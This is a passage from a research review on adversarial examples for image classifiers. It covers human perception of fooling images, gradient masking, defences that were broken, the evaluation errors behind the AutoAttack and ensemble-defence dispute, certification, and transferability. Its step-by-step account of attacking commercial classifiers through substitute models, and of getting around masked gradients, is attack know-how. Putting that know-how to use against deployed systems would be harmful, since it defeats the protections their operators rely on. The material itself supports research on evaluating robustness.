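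Firestone reviewed the reanalysis for the journal and argued in a signed review that both measures are valid because they answer different questions. Nguyen and colleagues had called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Firestone is right that any reliable above-chance agreement between people and the network, however slight, refutes that claim, and the reanalysis found such agreement in every experiment. Researchers still dispute why people agree with the network.

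Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out labels. They showed people ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the researchers picked alternatives that shared visible features with the image. For a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Firestone objected that the researchers had selected these alternatives by eye, and that Zhou and Firestone had never claimed people would rank the network's label first among all possible labels. Even so, people did barely better than chance on the harder test, although the network had chosen its label from a thousand options with over 99% confidence.

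Agreement between people and networks also depended on the choice of image. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced the most suggestive pattern for each class with the least suggestive one, agreement fell from well above chance to below it. For new static-like images that fooled two ImageNet networks, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. Firestone accepted this result but suggested that human eyes may not be sharp enough to see the relevant detail. Another experiment used images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. When the alternatives were similar-looking objects, any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time.

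Agreement above chance shows that people can connect something in an image with the network's label once they see that label in a list. It does not show that they would think of the label themselves, or that they normally recognise objects by the same features as the network. Zhou and Firestone similarly distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They also doubted that people could find the gibbon in the well-known altered panda image, even with only two labels to choose from. In their test with digits, the instructions ruled out the original digit as an answer because people still saw it. Their results are therefore consistent with the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

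### Recordings from monkey and human brains

Guo and colleagues looked for adversarial sensitivity in a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Because nobody can compute gradients for a brain, they fitted a network to the recordings and attacked that network. They showed the monkey the resulting images for a tenth of a second each, used the new responses to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days. For each limit on perturbation size, they measured how far the perturbation shifted a site's response, relative to how much that response normally varied between pictures.

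Single units in a standard network, ResNet-50, were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The gap between the sites and the trained networks could be larger than measured, because the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model. Perturbations with an average L2 length of 4.0 made pictures from a site's least preferred class excite it as strongly as pictures from its most preferred class.

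The monkey only had to keep its gaze fixed, so the experiment did not measure what it saw. In their reply, *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argue that sensitive neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for mistaken perception, since later stages of vision combine the signals of many neurons. Guo and colleagues' test with people fits this view, because people could hardly detect perturbations of length 1, which measurably changed the monkey's neural responses. Guo and colleagues left open whether the brain corrects such errors at later stages or primate vision is less robust than it seems.

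Human evidence of this kind is less direct. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans of people viewing photographs to build network models of the regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny targeted perturbations moved the predicted responses along brain-like directions in models based on robust networks, but not in models based on standard ones. The paper describes the effect of such perturbations on real human brain responses as unknown. Still, the predictions suggest that perturbations made on robust networks are more likely to mean something to people, which matters when an attack targets those networks.

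### Perturbations that change the correct label

The perturbations discussed so far mostly preserve the correct label, but limiting their size does not guarantee this. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for perturbations that change the label people would give but not the network's answer. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the network errs by failing to react to a real change.

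Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter 100 MNIST digits within the budget. For each digit, the program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and used that image as a guide for the changes. Forty people labelled the results, and the researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change per pixel (0 to 1 scale) | Method | Digits with a new label |
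|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

These percentages show that a perfect robustness score at these budgets would be undesirable. If an attacker can turn a 3 into a 5 within the budget, a network that still outputs "3" is wrong, but the usual test counts it as right. The percentages do not measure how often an ordinary attack changes the correct label, because an ordinary attack is designed to find the network's mistakes rather than to draw a convincing new digit.

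One of the networks in the study came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits. But it matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction), and only 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where that label no longer applies. Adversarial training had a similar problem. Among the digits whose label had changed at 0.3, a network trained against perturbations of that size matched people's labels on none, while an undefended network matched them on 33%.

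A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labeled image.

Whether a perturbation can change the correct label of a large photograph depends on how large the perturbation is allowed to be. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an L2 length of 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Guo and colleagues calculate that the 32-step perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues have a length of 48.7, so their size alone could not guarantee that the label stayed the same. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, no pixel can change enough to make a pineapple appear,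 and the L2 length cannot exceed about 12.2 at the usual image size.

The assumption that an attack leaves an image's correct label unchanged is less safe for small pictures, even when each pixel changes by at most 8/255 of its range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested their best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes. The network correctly classified 74% of the images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. From a small study with people on the images that fooled the network, they estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

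If those invalid images are all among the 26% that the network got wrong, valid failures make up only 16% of the total. The number of successful attacks would fall by nearly two-fifths, and robust accuracy would be 82% on the valid images, compared with 74% on all images. This correction is rough because the human study was small and the 26% includes any images that the network misclassified before the attack.

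The correction matters much less for undefended networks, where attacks at this budget typically succeed on almost every image. Removing 10% of the images as invalid would still leave about 90% of the original set as genuine failures. The real share of invalid images is probably smaller for these networks, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust.

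Some images have no single correct label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate pictures that people label differently, including some between a bird and a monkey and some between a frog and a turtle. The time people took to answer correlated with how much their answers varied. A network that gives either answer has not been fooled, so robustness tests should leave these pictures out.

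### Swaps between similar classes

An untargeted attack can also succeed by changing the predicted label from one dog breed to another, and 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs or other canines. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how often this happens when an example made on one network fools another. From 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, two attacks produced 289,244 examples that transferred. One of the attacks was PGD with a budget of 38/255, almost five times the usual budget.

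Of the examples made from pictures of canines, 84.6% were labeled as another kind of canine. The corresponding figures were 71.4% for birds and 51.3% for cats and their relatives, which have only 13 classes. Across all classes, 71.1% of the new labels were among the network's top five guesses for the unaltered photograph.

How much of the attack's success remains depends on which swaps count as harmless. In Ozbulak and colleagues' counts for eight animal groups, including canines, birds, primates and reptiles, swaps within a group make up 30% of all successes, so discarding only those leaves 70%. That figure is too high, because it still includes swaps between near-duplicate classes of manufactured objects, such as ImageNet's laptop and notebook computers. Discarding every swap to a label among the network's original top five guesses leaves 29%. That is too low, because the fifth guess for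 a photograph of a dog may be the sofa it is lying on. A fair figure for harmful errors is between 29% and 70% of the reported successes.

This discount hardly affects targeted attacks that aim for an unrelated label, such as those that made AlexNet call photographs ostriches.

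## How reliable are the measurements?

A measured robust accuracy is too high if the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, and too low if the attack does something the evaluation doesn't permit, such as changing an image more than the budget allows. Errors that make the figure too low are easier to find, because anyone with the altered image can measure the change, look at the picture and run the network on it again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, whereas the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

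*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the robust accuracy measured with that attack and the true robust accuracy. Researchers can narrow this gap by running several attacks and counting the network as robust on an image only if every attack fails. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is 0%.

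### Gradient masking in a one-pixel image

Take an image with a single pixel of brightness x = 0.5, whose correct label is A, and let the attacker change x by up to 0.1. Assume that A remains the correct label for every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6. The network computes a margin, the score for A minus the score for B:

m(x) = 0.54 − x

The network outputs A when the margin is positive and B when it is negative. The slope of the margin is −1, so brightening the pixel raises the loss. One FGSM step moves the pixel to 0.6, where the margin is −0.06 and the network wrongly outputs B.

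Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that rounding a network's scores very finely is enough to stop such an attack. Suppose the network rounds m to two decimal places. The rounded margin is 0.04 everywhere between x = 0.495 and x = 0.505, and the same attack now goes as follows:

1. The attacker computes the gradient at x = 0.5. It is zero, because a tiny change in brightness doesn't alter the rounded margin.
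2. The sign of zero is zero, so the update gives x′ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5.
3. PGD repeats the calculation at the same point and never moves.
4. The network still outputs A, so the attacker records the image as robust.

At x = 0.6, the rounded margin is still −0.06 and the network still outputs B. The adversarial example is still there, but following the gradient no longer leads to it.

Either of two simple changes to the attack recovers the lost direction. The attacker can compare the rounded margins at 0.45 and 0.55, which are 0.09 and −0.01, and divide the change by the distance between the two points to get a slope of −1. The attacker can also run the network with the rounding in place but ignore it when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced a general version of this second method, which replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation during backpropagation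 only. A few random guesses would also find the failure when there is only one pixel, but random guessing rarely works on a photograph with 150,528 values.

A smooth network can mask its gradient too. If the network multiplies its margin by 10,000 instead of rounding it, every label stays the same, but at x = 0.5 the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to around 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published network with this problem on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 81.3% on unaltered images and 79.7% under their attack with the usual loss. Accuracy fell to 41.2% when they used a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, which cancels any common multiplier.

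Randomness and long chains of computation can also make gradients misleading. If a network randomly resizes each image before classifying it, the gradient from one run applies only to that resizing. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradients from many random runs, and is a standard part of adaptive attacks on randomised defences.

### Defences and detectors that failed

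Some early defences tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed, even when the attacker didn't know that a detector was present. For example, two detectors trained to recognise altered images caught at least 98% of them on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for which their creators had made no claims, they caught 70% but also rejected 40% of unaltered images.

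Carlini and Wagner then attacked each of the ten detectors with a loss that measured both whether the classifier was wrong and whether the detector flagged the image, and all ten failed. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

Uesato and colleagues obtained a similar result with a detector based on a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is. The detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made with plain PGD when set to reject 1% of ordinary images. When they changed the attack to also raise the estimated probability, the detector caught none, and the altered images received higher probabilities than their originals. The low probabilities were therefore caused by the plain attack and are not a general property of adversarial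 examples. The result also weakens the early suggestion that adversarial examples are extremely improbable images, although a PixelCNN only estimates probability.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on three combinations of weak defences and finds that the combinations were not much harder to defeat than their separate parts.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, so they could not have picked only weak ones. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely. Against the seventh, Defense-GAN, they succeeded on 45% of the digits. The table gives some of the figures before and after the new attacks. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

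| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same coding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone | 47% | 47% |

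The pixel coding made adversarial training worse because the attack used during training was too weak to teach the network to resist stronger ones. For the randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which an attack counted only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy with random resizing still fell to 0%. The stricter test matters because a randomised network sometimes makes mistakes without being attacked. Tramèr and colleagues later found a defence that misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the network misclassified it.

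Two teams broke PixelDefend by different methods, which makes it a useful check on these results. The defence uses a PixelCNN to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers considered a direct gradient attack impractical because the gradient would have to pass back through the whole clean-up process. Athalye and colleagues approximated that gradient. Uesato and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at once by small random amounts, measured the loss for each change and for its opposite, and averaged the results to estimate which direction to move the image. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 75% to under 10% in their table (10% in the text). The two teams reported different starting accuracies because they implemented and tested the defence differently, but their final accuracies were almost the same.

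Existing attacks broke some defences. The winner of a 2017 defence competition cleaned images with a second network and had resisted more than 100 attacks made without knowledge of it. Uesato and colleagues' copy of the defence was 75% accurate on adversarial examples made against the classifier alone. Applying PGD to the cleaner and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

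By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own designers. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen such defences from leading conferences, chosen for variety, and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the original claim. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the loss jump when an image changed slightly. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

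The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole field, but the evidence against each one is strong. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted the designers of every defence. All but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The existing tests had failed mainly because designers reused attacks built for other defences, even though the tools for better attacks were already available.

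### A standard battery of attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a strong test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the scale-free loss. The third looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

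They ran it on 49 networks without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, including 13 where it was more than 10 percentage points lower, and 0.03 points higher for the other. Most of the adversarially trained networks lost only a few points. The original network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, went from 47.0% to 44.0%. The published figures were therefore almost always too high, but many were close enough to be useful.

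A robustness measurement can depend heavily on one choice, such as the attack's loss function. On one CIFAR-10 network, the version of PGD with the usual loss left 89.5% of images correctly classified, while the version with the scale-free loss left none. Square Attack left 35.8%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and later results support that caution. One defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network. On a network from the paper that proposed it, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. The two attacks may not have been run on identical networks, but the gap is large. Designing an adaptive attack requires someone to study how the defence works, which a fixed program like AutoAttack cannot do in advance.

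Researchers have also looked for symptoms of masking. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- one-step attacks do better than repeated ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each symptom is good evidence that the attack is failing, because a better attack would not behave this way, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the attack is working. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and that had passed the checklist in its designers' own tests. On 100 ImageNet classes, with perturbations of up to 4/255, adding the noise to an adversarially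 trained network seemed to raise its accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 random runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Most of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

### When the attack is wrong

A dispute in 2024 and 2025 shows how errors on both sides can affect the same measurement. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from many layers, and combines them to limit the influence of any one layer. The paper reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when three such networks voted. In November 2024 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero.

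Fort (2025) tried to reproduce the attack and found that it exceeded its limit of 8/255 (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*). The program ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. One of the published examples had changed by 83/255, about ten times the limit, and was visibly damaged.

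The attackers acknowledged the mistake. The corrected report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, adds results from a second team and gives these accuracies at 8/255 for a single network trained with the released code:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
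| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of the two teams' attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

One change to the PGD attack was to replace the defence's unusual method of combining predictions while building the attack images, then test those images on the full defence. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other change to the attack. Images built this way also fooled the full defence, which shows that the original method had mainly been masking the gradient.

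Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the network and an attack that stayed within the perturbation budget. This is consistent with the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues found, because the networks differ and Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, so chance alone could shift their figures by six or seven percentage points either way. The "near-zero" result was invalid, as Fort said, but Zhang and colleagues were still right that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

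Fort also argues that some successful attacks on this defence change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels, the audience mostly chose the network's wrong labels, such as "road" for a house. Two selected pictures are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the target class.

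Zhang and colleagues now recommend a simple safeguard in which one program saves the altered images to disk and a separate program measures the changes and runs the original defence on the saved files. This would have caught the budget error, but it cannot show whether a better attack exists.

Errors in attack code can also make networks seem more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tests 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It allows each attack the same number of passes through the network and records the smallest successful perturbation found at any step. At each perturbation budget, it compares the attack's result with the best result from all the attacks. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result at every budget, though smaller successful perturbations may still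 exist.

The same attack could score very differently from one software library to another. Croce and Hein's version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to small choices, including the loss function and the number of restarts. Some other implementations crashed or mishandled label numbers. A robust accuracy measured with the weaker version of an attack could be far too high, so the attack's name alone is not enough to judge a result.

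### Planted failures and attack curves

Researchers can test an attack by running it on a network known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues did this by replacing a network's last layer and retraining it so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find them all. The original attack on the multi-resolution defence found only 60%, so the defence's designers could have learned from this test that their robustness figures were unreliable.

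In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a researcher plants cases by giving a small share of training images a wrong label and training the network to reproduce it, then searches for a perturbation that restores the original label. With 1% of the images relabelled, the search restored the original label on 91.1% of the relabelled images whose wrong label an adversarially trained network had learned. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on 36.8% of the images it had classified correctly.

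These percentages describe different images. The method selects images near the boundary between two labels, and its perturbations turn a wrong answer into a right one, so they do not produce adversarial examples as defined here. The result shows that an average can hide inputs whose labels are unusually easy to change, which matters if a single failure would be serious. It does not show that the ordinary attack missed more than half of the failures.

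Tracking an attack step by step also has limits as a way to judge robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images for each of several small networks. Adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished these networks better. A smooth, steadily rising loss is therefore poor evidence of how robust a network is, at least for this one small design.

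### Proofs for a given image and budget

Exact verification can determine whether an adversarial example exists for one network, one image and one budget. In the one-pixel network, the margin 0.54 − x falls as the pixel gets brighter, so it is lowest at the top of the permitted range. With a budget of 0.03, the lowest margin is 0.01, which proves that no adversarial example exists. With a budget of 0.1, the lowest margin is −0.06, and the pixel value that produces it, 0.6, is an adversarial example.

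The usual deep network is harder to verify because it contains many units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the rest of the calculation is linear and a verifier can compute the lowest margin exactly. But n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 units. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow too fast for a large network. If the search runs out of time, it remains unknown whether an adversarial example exists.

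Certificates avoid some of this work by proving a looser bound. Interval bound propagation takes the permitted range of each pixel and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the winning label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. But the ranges may be too wide. Suppose two units a and b always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.5 + a − b. The true margin is always 0.5, but treating the two ranges separately gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the certificate fails even though no adversarial example exists.

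Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, often a thousand or more, and outputs the most common label. If that label wins with probability at least p, the smoothed classifier keeps it for every perturbation with an L2 length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed length is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 1.74, three times as much, so this guarantee doesn't cover the usual L∞ budget. It also depends on a statistical estimate of p, and it applies to the smoothed classifier only.

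A single valid counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas one more adversarial example hardly affects a claim of 60% robust accuracy. But a certificate covers only the stated image, norm and budget, not a rotation or a slightly larger change. Even within the budget, the guaranteed label may no longer be correct for the changed image, as the tests with altered digits showed.

Proofs and attacks together can bound robust accuracy closely. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two, and only about 64 of the 10,000 test digits remain undecided. Uesato and colleagues also cite evidence that PGD comes close to the exact worst case in small networks. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, however, Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable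 defences could not yet match adversarial training at large budgets.

### Which failures affect the case for adversarial examples?

Most of the failed replications concern defences. When a better attack reduces a network's accuracy from 75% to 10%, it finds adversarial examples that the earlier attack missed, which strengthens the evidence that they are common. Defences based on adversarial training held up better. Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free search fooled an adversarially trained network on only 0.2% of images where PGD, a gradient-based attack, had failed, though this does not prove that the network is robust.

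The budget error found by Fort is a more direct threat, because it made adversarial examples seem easier to find than they were. But the corrected attack still reduced the defence's accuracy from 88.9% to about 11%. A similar error could not easily explain the first reports on undefended networks, since several groups wrote their own attacks and reported how much the pixels had changed. Unfair comparisons of transfer attacks affect the claims about transfer instead, and failures to reproduce experiments on non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse) affect the claims about what explains adversarial examples.

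The verified MNIST network has no adversarial example within the stated budget for at least 93% of its test digits, so not every accurate network has one near almost every input. The evidence that attacks almost always succeed comes from networks trained without a defence.

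## When does an example made for one network fool another?

The transfer rates reported in 2013 came from small digit classifiers. Later studies tested photographs, commercial services and networks of very different designs, and found rates from about 1% to more than 90%. The rate depends on the size of the perturbation, the designs of the two networks, the data they learned from, the strength of the attack, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. It also depends on which images the researchers choose and how they count successes.

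### What counts as a success

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, report the fooling rate, which counts only examples that fool the source. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, use a stricter version that also excludes images the target got wrong before the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred attacks and count every altered image that the target mislabels, even if the attack failed on the source or the target was wrong about the original.

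This last measure can make transfer look common when it is rare. Wang and colleagues ran 27 gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on other networks. The attacks' success rates ranged from 36.5% to 95.3% against VGG-16, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% against an adversarially trained network. Because even the weakest attack succeeded about 40% of the time against this second network, most of these successes are probably photographs it misclassifies without any attack.

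The choice of images matters too. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used 100 photographs that all five of their networks labelled correctly. This keeps ordinary errors out of the count but favours easy photographs, which are probably harder than average to push across a decision boundary.

### Copying a classifier through its answers

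An attacker without a copy of the target can train a substitute, as Biggio and colleagues had done with malware detectors. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed a version for deep networks that needs nothing but the target's labels:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as 150 handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record the label it gives each one.
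3. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
4. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's score for the recorded label, move every pixel by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign, and add the result to the set as a new image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then run FGSM on the finished substitute and send the altered images to the target.

Step 4 doubles the set each time, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. It also places the new images where the substitute's output changes fastest, so that the target's outputs give more information about the target's decision boundaries. Training on random noise images did not work.

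Papernot and colleagues tried the method on MetaMind, a company that trained networks on data its customers uploaded. The resulting digit network was 95% accurate but misclassified 84% of the altered digits at ε = 0.3. When the attackers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 79%. The attacks worked even though the two substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate.

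The substitute's design seems to have a moderate effect on success, though Papernot and colleagues conclude that it has little. They tried nine designs against a network of their own at ε = 0.4, and the success rate ranged from 43% to 76%. The best substitute had the same design as the target.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers run by Amazon and Google with only 800 queries to each. They made the adversarial examples using a substitute model, a logistic regression, which scores each label by a weighted sum of the pixels. At ε = 0.3, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the altered digits and Google's 89%, while both misclassified about 8% of unaltered ones.

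These results are weaker evidence about deep networks than they might seem. Amazon's documentation showed that its service also used logistic regression, so the attack transferred between two linear classifiers of the same type. Google did not disclose its method. In all three commercial tests, the researchers had uploaded the MNIST training digits themselves, so they knew exactly which data the target was trained on.

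Liu and colleagues raised this last objection and chose a harder target, Clarifai.com, an image-labelling service whose network, training data and list of labels they did not know. They altered photographs to fool ImageNet networks and sent them to Clarifai.com, without first training a substitute on its answers. Both untargeted and targeted examples transferred. This is better evidence that transfer can happen without shared training data, or at least without the attacker arranging for the data to be shared.

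Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow also measured transfer within and between types of classifier on MNIST. They trained five deep networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits, and examples made for one fooled another at least 49% of the time at ε = 0.3. The rate was above 94% for logistic regressions. In the tests between types, which used a slightly smaller budget, deep networks were the hardest to fool, misreading 0.8% to 38% of the examples made for other classifiers. Decision trees, which classify an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, misread 47% to 89%. The lowest rates may be partly due to weaker attacks, because the perturbations made for decision trees were about a tenth as large as the rest.

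### Larger perturbations transfer more often

In one of the digit tests by Papernot, Jha and colleagues, raising the perturbation budget ε from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the transfer rate from 22% to 85%. But a budget of 0.5 is too large for a fair test, because it would let an attacker erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey.

Liu and colleagues also found that larger perturbations transferred better on ImageNet. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size below 2 brightness levels fooled the source network but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, examples made with an optimiser on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Examples made with a single gradient step did at least as well for most pairs of networks, with rates of 75% to 93%, although they sometimes failed to fool the source network.

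Perturbations of 23 brightness steps are almost three times as large as a budget of 8/255 allows. At the usual image size, their L2 length is about 35, nearly twice that of the change that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple, so they may be large enough to change an image's correct label. Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest gradient step that would fool both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They found one for every image, but some images had to change by up to 81 brightness steps, about a third of the full range.

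Tramèr and colleagues investigated why larger perturbations transfer more often. Starting from each test digit, they moved in a straight line and recorded where each classifier's prediction first changed. In the adversarial direction for a small neural network, that network's decision boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the digit. Along the same line, another undefended classifier's boundary was on average 0.32 closer or further away. A perturbation slightly longer than needed to fool the first network will therefore usually cross both boundaries, which fits the higher transfer rates found for enlarged perturbations in 2013.

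The boundaries were also close together in random directions and along lines towards real digits of another class. The classifiers had therefore learned similar boundaries in general, not only in the directions that attacks use. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps between boundaries in its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was because of how their program combined several two-class machines.

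They repeated the measurement with a target network that had undergone an early form of adversarial training. The average gap between the boundaries grew from 0.32 to 0.63, but an attacker using perturbations of length 5 would still go well past both. The training had hardly moved the boundary, and they attribute the training's apparent success against white-box attacks to gradient masking.

### Directions that fool two classifiers at once

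A single successful direction could be a coincidence, so Tramèr and colleagues counted how many independent directions cause a mistake. A small perturbation raises the loss by roughly its length times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. If a perturbation along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as a mistake requires, then any perturbation of the same length also causes a mistake if its cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5.

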